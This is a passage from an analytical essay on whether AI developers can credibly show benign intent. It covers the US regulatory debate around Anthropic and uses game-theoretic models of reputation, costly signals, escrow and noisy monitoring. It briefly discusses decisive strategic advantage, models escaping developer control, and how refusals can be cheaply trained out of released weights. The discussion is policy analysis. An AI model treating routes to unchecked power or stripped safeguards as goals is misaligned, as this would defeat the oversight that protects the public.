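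Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggests for the law. This fits the argument that a company can exercise only so much restraint alone, but also the less flattering explanation that proposing a rule is easier than following it. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new laws since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. The prospects have improved since the midterm elections, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours expects that a strong standalone bill will still be difficult to pass. Supporters could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential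 veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250. Winning over enough Republicans might mean weakening the rules until they were of little use.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. He says that Amodei's November plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. It argues for product liability instead, because damages depend on the harm a product does, whereas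 an audit can cost a start-up as much as it costs a large company.

Amodei's main reply is that the law would exempt smaller companies. A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 indicates where the line might fall. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That answers much of Sacks's point about small models, but a company just above the line would still carry a heavier burden relative to its revenue than its larger rivals. A $20 million compliance bill would take 4 per cent of $500 million in revenue but only 0.04 per cent of $50 billion. The exemption also has a drawback, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download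 and strip of their safeguards.

On liability, Amodei's November essay answers a complaint Townhall had made about his September one. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that complying with regulation should not protect a company from paying for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. He wants both liability and regulation, and thezvi agrees that liability alone isn't enough. One reason may be that a company can't pay damages worth more than everything it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the worst catastrophes.

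Sacks also asks why the companies need a law before they slow down. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead", since their two companies dominated the frontier and said their lead was growing. If he is right about that lead, they could slow down together without being overtaken, which weakens the competitive argument for a law. But they would have to trust each other, and an agreement between them might break antitrust law. Sacks himself accused them of wanting to form a cartel. A statute would avoid that difficulty because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitor.

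Capture can also produce a law that is too lenient on the companies that helped write it, and exempting small firms does not prevent this. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Under the draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) called the draft a bad joke.

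The draft would have overridden some state laws, but Amodei says in his November essay that a federal law should mostly be a minimum on which states can build. This is a concession to critics, though the bill's wording will matter more than the essay. In 2025, Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it", but sincere people can still write rules that suit them. On this view, lawmakers should ask what a bill would let the government do, whether or not its sponsor is sincere.

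### Who checks the regulator?

A government that can block a model can abuse that power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The paper proposes that Congress create an expert agency. The episode therefore also supports legislation, since the government intervened without a law written for the purpose.

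Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's draft bill went further by letting only the Commerce Department ask for a suspension and only a federal judge in Washington order one. These limits protect companies from a vindictive official, but they make it harder to stop a dangerous model. An evaluator might have serious doubts about a model's disposition and still be unable to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent.

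The evaluators need checking as well. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that it receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. Even then, an evaluator hoping for another contract would have a reason not to report bad news. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose who assesses them. Supporters of verification still have to trust somebody, but they can divide that trust among agencies, courts and evaluators with different interests.

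### Compliance without character

If the law makes every developer take the same precautions, the precautions no longer distinguish a benign company from an opportunist. An overseer who initially gave a developer a 1 per cent chance of being benign should still give it 1 per cent, however long it takes the required precautions. Slowing down under a legal order would not "buy goodwill for the next conversation", as Sacks told the companies that slowing down voluntarily would.

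Supporters of this view accept that loss because the public gets the precautions either way. Companies also remain free to do more than the law requires, and whatever they do beyond it can still be informative. Breaking the law may reveal more than obeying it, since a company that hides a training run from an inspector gives much stronger evidence about its intentions than one that submits its paperwork on time.

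A company can also comply with the law without taking it seriously. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and thinks Anthropic could game one too. Anthropic already has one safety document written for California's AI law and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that thezvi regards as the real one. Tighter rules can close some loopholes, but a developer that wants to evade the purpose of a rule will look for others. Where it finds one, or where the authorities can no longer enforce the law, the developer's intentions matter again, and years of compulsory compliance will have revealed very little about them.

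## The case that no reputation can bind a developer that gains decisive power

A law or a reputation restrains a developer only while others can take away something it values. A developer or state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer face that threat, so sceptics conclude that neither its past promises nor its record would bind it.

The game between a developer and an overseer shows how the restraint disappears. A trusted developer gets 2 in each period by taking care. If it cuts corners it gets a larger payoff, T, but the overseer then restricts it and it gets 1 in every later period. Cutting corners therefore gains it T − 2 today and loses it 1 per period from then on, so it keeps taking care only if its discount factor is high enough:

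δ ≥ (T − 2)/(T − 1).

In the original game, T is 3 and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. If T rises to 21, the developer needs a discount factor of 0.95, and if T rises to 1,002, it needs about 0.999. A bigger temptation requires more patience, but a sufficiently patient developer would still resist it.

Even a patient developer has no reason to stay careful if the overseer cannot punish it. Suppose the overseer can reduce a distrusted developer's payoff only to P, instead of to 1. The discount factor required to keep the developer careful is then (T − 2)/(T − P). Even with T at 3, it rises to 0.91 when P is 1.9. When P reaches 2, the developer loses nothing by being distrusted, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

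An opportunistic developer that expects to gain decisive power also has every reason to behave well beforehand, since an early lapse could lead overseers to stop it. The more it expects to gain from that power, the more it would sacrifice to keep a clean record.

### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest study the same difficulty between states. They ask how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use an AI-enabled decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". Two problems make this difficult.

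The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a signal sent under today's constraints may mean little once AI has made the sender much more powerful. If AI brought enormous economic growth, a forfeit that would be ruinous today might become trivial. Public promises also weaken, because voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gains by it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may not need those dealings.

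The *type shift problem* is that intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance changes what leaders want. No official has ever held such power, so an adversary cannot judge from experience how one would use it and may assume the worst. A bigger penalty helps with the power shift, but a penalty that would deter today's leaders may not deter successors who want dominance more.

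### Four costly signals

A benign party might try to prove its intent through costly signals. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts these by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The first three examples below come from CSET's 2023 report, which applied this scheme to AI, and the last comes from Patell and Guest.

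| Signal | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Assets that a third party returns if the sender keeps its word |

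Patell and Guest build a small game for each signal. In the tying-hands game, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first makes a commitment that carries a penalty of *m* if it later exploits a decisive advantage. State B sees the commitment and chooses whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | State B |
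|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| B waits and A exploits | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| B waits and A refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here c is each side's loss from war, V_D is the value of dominance to an aggressive A, and V_B is B's loss if A exploits B. B would rather fight than be exploited, so V_B is greater than c. Suppose c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100.

At the last move, if m is 60, an aggressive A would get −10 by exploiting its advantage and 0 by refraining, so it refrains. B foresees this and waits. Both types of A make the commitment, because B would take a failure to commit as a sign that A will exploit its advantage, and would attack. If m is only 30, an aggressive A gets 20 by exploiting its advantage, so the commitment fails. In general, both types can commit and then refrain in equilibrium only if V_D ≤ m.

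In this equilibrium, B never learns which type it faces. If only a restrained A made the commitment, B could safely wait whenever it saw one, so an aggressive A would make it too and get at least 0 instead of the −10 it gets from war. Patell and Guest find one exception, a rather special kind of aggressor that so fears losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than leave the lead unused. If leaving it unused lowers A's payoff by at least 10, a penalty of 60 or more lets B tell the types apart.

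An aggressive party would therefore imitate a *tying hands* signal, but this does no harm if the penalty for breaking its word is large enough to make it keep it. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would be some penalty, because a country might prefer outgrowing its rivals as an admired power to ruling them as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself.

An aggressive party has more reason than a restrained one to pay a *sunk cost*. In the example, a restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also lets it collect 50 from dominance. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained A. The garage warranty worked the other way, because it cost the honest mechanic less than it cost a dishonest one. The payment also doesn't change A's later choice, since the money is gone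 whatever A does next.

*Installment costs* fail for the same reason, since the sender owes them whether or not it keeps its promise. In Quek's example of a nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Quek adds that if the sender can stop paying, it needs some further commitment to make the installments believable. A state that had outgrown its rivals could stop paying at any time.

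An aggressive party would also imitate a benign party's use of *reducible costs*, but this can also be harmless. A hands over m at the start and gets it back only if it refrains, so if m is at least V_D, even an aggressive A prefers to refrain and get the refund. The threshold is the same as for tying hands, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether voters or foreign governments care enough to impose it.

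Observers may not draw these distinctions. Quek asked 1,707 American adults whether a country that had threatened war would carry out its threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiment concerned threats, for which sunk costs can be good evidence of resolve. But if people judge promises of restraint the same way, a large sacrifice could reassure them even when an aggressor would have made it more willingly than a benign actor.

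The type shift can undo even a commitment that would otherwise work. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. If the new leaders would exploit it, B expects to lose p × V_B by waiting and c by fighting, so it waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

The limit in the example is 10 per cent. If the chance of such a change is 2 per cent each year, the cumulative chance stays just below the limit for five years and passes it in the sixth. This calculation assumes that the penalty would not deter the new leaders. A penalty of 60 would still deter leaders who valued dominance at 50, but not leaders who valued it at 200.

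### From states to companies

Patell and Guest wrote about the United States, and not everything they found applies to a company. To adapt the model, let B be a government that can shut a developer down before it gains a decisive advantage.

The result about sunk costs applies here too. A developer that planned to exploit its power would give up more revenue to avoid a shutdown than one that wanted nothing from that power. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly decisions may be fair evidence of how the company behaves under present conditions, but on this reasoning it is weak evidence of what the company would do if nobody could stop it. The model assumes, however, that a restrained party gains nothing by getting ahead. A developer that hoped to cure diseases with its AI might value the lead as highly as an opportunist would and give up as much to keep it, but outsiders would still struggle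 to tell the two apart.

Type shift seems at least as serious for a company. Its board can replace the chief executive, its owners can sell it, and its government may acquire its most strategic capabilities. Patell and Guest raise the possibility that the US government will become more closely entwined with AI companies. After any of these changes, the people who made a promise might no longer decide whether to keep it.

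A company also deserves less benefit of the doubt than a state, because a government loses far less by closing a data centre than by fighting a nuclear power. If stopping the developer meant a loss of 1 instead of 10, and exploitation could still mean a loss of 100, the government should act on any chance of exploitation above 1 per cent.

In one respect, though, a company is easier to bind than a nation. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* cites the standard view in international relations that nations struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peace. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, as long as its government is stronger than it is. To escape all punishment, it would have to become more powerful than that government, and a lead of a few months over its competitors would not be enough. This would reassure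 foreign states less, because the same government might want to use the company's lead against them.

### Can anyone know another's intentions?

International relations scholars debated whether states can judge each other's intentions long before anyone applied the question to AI. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that others cannot reliably judge a state's intentions from its domestic characteristics or its behaviour. Rosato's 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, gives the reasons. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals doesn't help much either, since a state that wants only to be safe may plan to eliminate its rivals.

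The last point applies closely to AI. A developer could sincerely want the technology to be safe and conclude that the surest way to make it safe is to get ahead and stop everyone else. That developer would not have benign intent as defined here, even though its goals were benign.

Rosato also doubts that a state's conduct can reveal its intentions. States rarely disarm enough to prove that their intentions are benign, because doing so would leave them vulnerable. The great security institutions have not been able to force powerful members to obey the rules. Past actions are informative only if the same leader has the same goals and faces the same conditions at home and abroad, which power shift and type shift rule out. Even if a state could read another's present intentions with confidence, it would not know the other's future intentions.

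Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in the same journal in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Kydd had already argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can reassure one another if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he concluded that benign states can reassure each other however little trust they start with.

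*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) models two players who meet twice and each choose, both times, whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile player's payoffs are the same except that it gets 2 from exploitation and 1 from mutual cooperation. Payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by a factor α, which sets its stakes relative to the second. Let *t* be the chance that the other player is benign.

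A hostile player that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first meeting. It can expect to gain 2t in the second by exploiting a benign partner's trust, so it doesn't pretend if α is at least 2t. A benign player also expects to gain 2t by revealing itself, but if t is below one half, its expected loss from cooperating in the first meeting is α(1 − 2t). It cooperates if α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). Cooperation therefore identifies benign players whenever α is between these two limits, and there is always a gap between them. If t is 10 per cent, the stakes of the first meeting have to be between 20 and 25 per cent of those of the second.

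A decisive advantage closes that gap. Suppose the hostile player expects 3 instead of 2 from exploiting its partner in the second meeting. It will pretend to be benign unless α is at least 0.3, but a benign player still won't risk cooperating if α is above 0.25, so no value of α separates the two. Kydd's method needs an early test that a benign party will risk, but in which a hostile party would give up at least as much by pretending as it expects to gain later. A developer on its way to unchecked power may never face such a test.

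Kydd's main historical example has the same limitation. Mikhail Gorbachev reassured American leaders by withdrawing Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, steps an expansionist would not have taken. But Soviet power was declining, whereas a developer nearing a decisive lead would be gaining power.

One answer is to limit how far ahead any developer can get. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder models a declining state that adopts limited containment, short of war, towards a rising one, and finds that this reduces the rising state's incentive to mislead. An overseer that limited developers' leads might likewise learn more from how they behaved.

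People also respond to reassurance less than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, play Kydd's game for small sums of money. As expected, benign pairs cooperated most often when the first meeting had intermediate stakes. But even when players were told their partner had a two-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs cooperated in the second meeting at most 54 per cent of the time. When the chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes. Governments may not behave like students playing for a dollar, but it would be optimistic to expect officials to be more trusting when their country's survival is at risk.

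### When the lead is uncertain

Patell and Guest point out that rival governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that it would abuse one. The first doubt is reasonable, because the holder would have to limit its enemies' retaliation to a tolerable level, and even very capable AI might not make that possible.

A rival that put each of these three chances at 50 per cent, given the one before, would see a 12.5 per cent risk of being trampled. That is above the 10 per cent limit in the example, so it would attack. If American restraint persuaded it to lower only the last estimate to 25 per cent, the risk would fall to about 6 per cent and it would wait. Partial reassurance can therefore be enough to prevent a war. It may not have to be permanent either, if the rival expects to catch up.

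This reply is a good argument for expecting peace between states, but it doesn't show that a reputation would bind anyone. The rival waits because it thinks the danger is small enough to tolerate, and anyone who did gain the advantage would be as free as the sceptics say. An overseer that would lose little by stopping a company might not accept even a 6 per cent risk. Doubts about such an advantage may also fade as AI improves, which would make reassurance harder when it matters most.

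### Making the harmful act impossible

Patell and Guest also consider measures that don't rely on reputation. One is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action taken now that makes it extremely difficult or impossible to do the harmful thing later. If others could be sure the guarantee was in place, they would not have to care what the developer wanted or who might be in charge of it in ten years.

A guarantee about an AI system could cover either what the system is able to do or what it is disposed to do. For the first kind, the developer would remove abilities such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks, which tend to emerge as models become more capable in general. For the second, the system would have these abilities but refuse to use them for domination, even on its operator's orders, perhaps because its model specification required it to respect other countries' sovereignty.

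A developer's guarantee about its models' disposition depends on its technical skill as well as its sincerity. Nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply train the refusals away. Outsiders would have to confirm that the known systems have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist. A model that would never attack anyone might still help invent a technology that others could use to attack, or help build a successor without the same disposition. A guarantee that every successor had to inherit might prevent the second problem, but it could also lock in a mistake.

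*Escrow* is less absolute. In this arrangement, which uses reducible costs, a developer or state deposits something valuable with an independent third party and forfeits it if it breaks its promise. In principle the parties can make the deposit as large as they need, but Patell and Guest identify three obstacles.

The first question is when to return the deposit. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressor can wait until then and strike the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing computer chips in a country over which the depositor has little control. The depositor could keep using the chips remotely while the agreement lasted, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. This has a further advantage with an AI developer, which might also lose part of the computing power that sustained its lead, depending on how many chips it had elsewhere.

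The amount is also hard to set. The deposit has to be worth at least as much as dominance would be to the most aggressive party that might control it, and few governments or shareholders would agree to that. If AI made its owner vastly richer, even a huge deposit might look small. The parties could increase the deposit as the economy grew, or use things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

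Finally, a party strong enough to ignore everyone else may be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it detected a breach, so the aggressor would have to attack its victim and the holder at the same time. Leskelä's proposal for a powerful arbitrator to verify agreements between future AI systems has a similar problem. The arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than any of the systems it judged. The proposal assumes that no single system has a decisive advantage, so it offers little protection once one party has pulled ahead of everyone, including the arbitrator.

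## Whether a reputation lasts when conduct is only partly seen

A developer can lose its reason to behave well if outsiders see too little of what it does, even if it never comes near decisive power. The basic case for reputation assumed that the overseer sees every careful act and every cut corner. In practice, overseers see test results, incident reports and leaks, which are imperfect evidence of conduct because careful companies sometimes have accidents and careless ones sometimes avoid them.

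Mailath and Samuelson show how this kind of noise affects the game between developer and overseer. Suppose the overseer receives either a clean or a bad report after each period. The report is clean with probability 2/3 if the developer took care and 1/3 if it cut corners. As before, the overseer initially believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer always takes care.

When the overseer saw everything, each careful act in a period of distrust at least doubled that probability. If the overseer instead relies on imperfect reports and thinks care and haste equally likely, a clean report raises the probability by a third and a bad one lowers it by a third. A careful developer gets about two clean reports for every bad one, so three periods of care raise the probability by about 19 per cent, whereas three periods in full view would have multiplied it by eight.

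In terms of relative entropy, the overseer's forecasting error in such a period falls from 0.69 to

(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057.

The errors can still total at most 4.61 over the whole game, but that now allows about 81 periods of distrust. At δ = 0.99, the developer's guaranteed payoff drops from 1.87 to 0.37, well below the 1 it can always get by cutting corners. δ has to rise to 0.999 to bring the guarantee back to 1.84.

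The table extends the calculation to other levels of accuracy. Its last column gives the most that a patient developer could earn if everyone knew it was an opportunist, so that only the threat of restriction kept it careful. Those figures use a formula from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003).

| How often reports are right | Possible periods of distrust | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | Guarantee at δ = 0.999 | Most a known opportunist can earn |
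|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 6.6 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 9 times in 10 | 12.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.88 |
| 2 times in 3 | 81 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 1 |
| 3 times in 5 | 229 | 0 | 1.54 | 1 |

Noise weakens threats even more than it weakens reputation. When reports are right only two times in three, false alarms trigger enough punishments to wipe out everything a developer could gain by taking care. A very patient developer whose character is in doubt can still expect at least 1.84. Better reports help both mechanisms, and raising their accuracy from two in three to nine in ten raises that minimum nearly as much as making the developer ten times more patient. People who want to rely on a developer's record therefore have their own reason to support outside checks.

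### Why an opportunist's reputation runs out

Noise also makes a reputation hard to keep. Cripps and colleagues proved this under three assumptions:

1. Every report is possible whatever the developer does, so no single report proves a lapse.
2. Given enough reports, the overseer could work out from their frequencies how the developer had been acting.
3. The overseer has a single best response to the committed type's conduct, and an opportunist who received that response would gain by acting differently.

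The game with noisy reports satisfies all three, since trust is the best response to care and a trusted developer gains 1 by cutting corners. By the theorem, if the developer is an opportunist, the probability that the overseer gives to the committed type eventually falls to zero in every equilibrium. The players then behave as they would if the developer's type had been known all along, which with these reports means that the developer always chooses haste and the overseer always restricts it.

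The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the overseer stayed in doubt forever. The reports would then have stopped helping it to tell the two types apart, so it would have to believe that even an opportunist was now taking care. It would trust the developer, and no single report would change its mind. An opportunistic developer would eventually realise that it could cut a corner with almost no loss of trust, and would do so. The overseer's belief that even an opportunist was taking care would then be wrong.

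A single bad report does little damage to the developer's reputation. In a rough calculation, an overseer that is 99 per cent sure the developer is committed to care, and assumes an opportunist would always cut corners, is still 98 per cent sure after one bad report. If the developer kept cutting corners, that confidence would typically fall to 50 per cent after about 20 periods. If the overseer could see all of the developer's conduct, it would lose that confidence at the first lapse.

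The theorem also implies that overseers eventually become certain of a truly committed developer's character. They might never become certain under perfect observation, because an opportunist can then copy good conduct forever. But overseers learn an opportunist's type from its lapses, and if one lapse could cause a catastrophe, they may learn it only after the catastrophe.

The theorem sets no limit on how long a reputation can last, so "temporary" could mean five years or five hundred. The earlier guarantee holds the overseer's initial belief fixed and applies as the developer becomes more patient, whereas Cripps and colleagues hold the developer's patience fixed and let time run on. Both results can hold in the same game. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium in which the developer expects a payoff of more than 1.75 at the outset, but the relationship almost certainly ends in permanent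 haste and restriction.

Someone who relies on a developer's record could argue that a reputation lasting five hundred years lasts long enough, but nobody knows whether it will last that long. If it doesn't, the people who depend on the developer in later years bear the loss, and its models may be most dangerous in those years.

Supporters of legislation can point out that a law can change the third assumption. An expected fine of more than 1 removes the gain from cutting corners, so the theorem no longer applies. A reputation for care could then last indefinitely, though mainly because of the fine.

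### When the developer may have changed

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation can have lasting effects if something keeps renewing doubt about a player's type. A change in a company's leaders, owners or investors renews that doubt. Patell and Guest treated such changes as a reason to discount promises, but the changes can also give a company a lasting reason to prove itself.

In *Public trust and government betrayal*, Phelan (2006) models a government that can either tax households at a normal rate or confiscate everything they produce. A trustworthy government only ever taxes, while an opportunistic one chooses between the two. In each period there is a small chance that one kind replaces the other without households noticing. Households see every confiscation, so their uncertainty is about which kind is now in power.

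In the equilibrium that Phelan studies, an opportunistic government betrays households at random while their trust recovers. It can't confiscate every time, because few households produce anything just after a betrayal. A government that held back then would give up little and earn an excellent reputation. It also can't always hold back, because households would then expect good conduct from either type of government, and it would lose nothing by betraying them.

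The figures below apply Phelan's formulas to an example. The tax takes 20 per cent of output and production costs take another 40 per cent, so households produce only if they think the risk of confiscation is at most one half. In each period, an opportunistic government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming trustworthy, and a trustworthy one has a 4 per cent chance of becoming opportunistic. The government's discount factor is 0.99.

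| Quiet periods since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 26% | 51% |
| 1 | 3% | 47% | 51% |
| 2 | 7% | 65% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 79% | 58% |
| 4 | 26% | 91% | 68% |
| 5 | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Trust returns gradually, and an opportunist is certain to betray once everyone trusts it. If a government taxes normally when fully trusted, households' belief that it is benign rises to 96 per cent, because an opportunist would have betrayed them. If AI developers behaved like this, a few years without incident after a scandal would be weak evidence of reform, and a developer's conduct once fully trusted would be much better evidence.

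The model shouldn't be read as a forecast, because Phelan assumes that strategies depend only on households' current belief. Phelan also describes another equilibrium, in which an opportunist that has regained full trust keeps it by never confiscating again. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, lecture notes from MIT, calls this kind of restriction problematic for deciding which equilibrium to expect, but fine for a descriptive model. Phelan notes that trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, and suspects it would do so in the model if households could see the government running short of money. Similarly, an overseer might watch a developer's finances as well as its conduct.

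Mailath and Samuelson summarise a more general result from *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each period that a new developer takes over, and a 1 per cent chance that any newcomer is committed to care. The overseer's belief that the developer is committed to care then never falls below one in 100,000, however bad the record. With reports that are right two times in three and δ = 0.999, this guarantees the developer a payoff of about 1.56 from any point in the game onwards, so its reputation is always worth rebuilding.

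A reputation can also last longer if customers think the firm might change for the worse. In another model by Mailath and Samuelson, customers worry that a competent firm has been replaced by an inept one. Without replacements, they would eventually become so sure of the firm's competence that one bad result would hardly change their minds, and the firm would stop making an effort. When replacement is possible, a competent firm has to keep showing that it is still competent, and it will do so as long as the effort required is small enough.

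For an AI company, the change might be a founder's departure, a sale, or new investors with a stronger claim on profits. Everyone can see a new chief executive arrive, but outsiders have much more trouble seeing whether managers have stopped listening to the safety team, which is closer to the hidden change in these models. Overseers who suspect such a change will take each bad report more seriously, which gives sincere managers a reason to keep demonstrating care. But managers who inherit a good reputation can also use it up by taking less care while overseers still trust them.

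*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) comes closer to the problem of a model's disposition. In the paper, the quality of a firm's product depends on past investment and is not chosen directly, much as a model's conduct depends partly on earlier safety work. The firm's incentive to invest is strongest when its reputation is low if customers learn from good news, and when its reputation is high if they learn from failures. In the second case, a firm whose reputation has collapsed may stop investing.

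Outsiders learn about AI safety mostly from incidents, which are bad news. This would give a respected developer a reason to avoid scandal but a disgraced one little reason to improve. An audit that a developer could pass as well as fail would give the disgraced one more reason to improve, because passing would be good news.

### Short records and ratings

A reputation can also last if overseers never see enough of the record to learn the developer's type. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which each customer sees only a fixed number of recent periods. An opportunist behaves well until the visible record is clean, exploits the resulting trust at once, and starts again. The reputation lasts in the sense that the opportunist can always rebuild it, but an overseer would hardly want this arrangement.

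Ratings are better at sustaining a reputation. In a model by Ekmekci, an agency sees all the reports but publishes only a current grade. Customers trust the firm when its grade is high and punish it for a while when its grade is low. The firm makes an effort whenever it is not being punished, and punishments are rare. Customers can't tell from a high grade whether the firm is committed or opportunistic, so its incentive to make an effort never disappears.

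An auditor that published an assurance level and kept its evidence confidential would resemble this agency. But the scheme depends on hiding information that would reveal the developer's type, and a regulator with a duty to prevent catastrophes could hardly promise not to look at that information.

### Overseers who plan ahead

The guarantees so far apply to observers who each care about one period. They are weaker when the observer is a regulator or rival state, which may withhold trust because it fears how the developer would respond later. Benign developers do especially badly in this case.

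Mailath and Samuelson present a result, based on work by Schmidt, that gives a patient player its full guarantee if the conduct it wants to be known for leaves the other side with the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. The other side then has nothing more to lose. Benign conduct doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves the overseer with much to lose. The overseer gets 3 by trusting a careful developer and can always secure 1 by restricting the developer.

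A more general result by Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas rules out only responses that would give the observer less than it can guarantee itself. Restricting a careful developer gives the overseer a payoff of 2, so the result doesn't rule out that response. The developer's guaranteed payoff is therefore 0, however patient it is.

A developer could in theory do better with a reputation for punishing anyone who refused to trust it. Evans and Thomas show that if there is some chance a player imposes ever longer punishments, a very patient player can get almost the best payoff that the other side would tolerate. A company that withdrew its products from every country that regulated it would build this sort of reputation and might get its way, but it would not give evidence of benign intent.

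Imperfect observation can help a player build a reputation. A long-lived observer may keep to a pattern because it fears punishment, and so never find out whether the punishment would come. Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer show that this fear can fade when each side sees the other's actions imperfectly, because apparent departures from the pattern then happen by accident and the observer learns how the other player reacts. An overseer might get similar evidence on purpose by easing a restriction slightly and watching what the developer does. The result still requires the developer to be much more patient than the overseer, which is a demanding condition when the developer is a company and the overseer is a state.

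### When the right act looks wrong

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning player do harm. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a car mechanic whose wish to look good now destroys all the value of dealing with him.

Suppose half the cars that come in need a new engine and half need a tune-up, and drivers can't tell which. The right repair gives the driver and the mechanic a payoff of 1 each, and the wrong one gives them each -2. The mechanic is honest, but drivers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Later drivers see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them.

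Each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. After seven in a row, drivers put the probability at 56 per cent. An eighth would raise it to 72 per cent, which is above the 67 per cent at which they stop coming.

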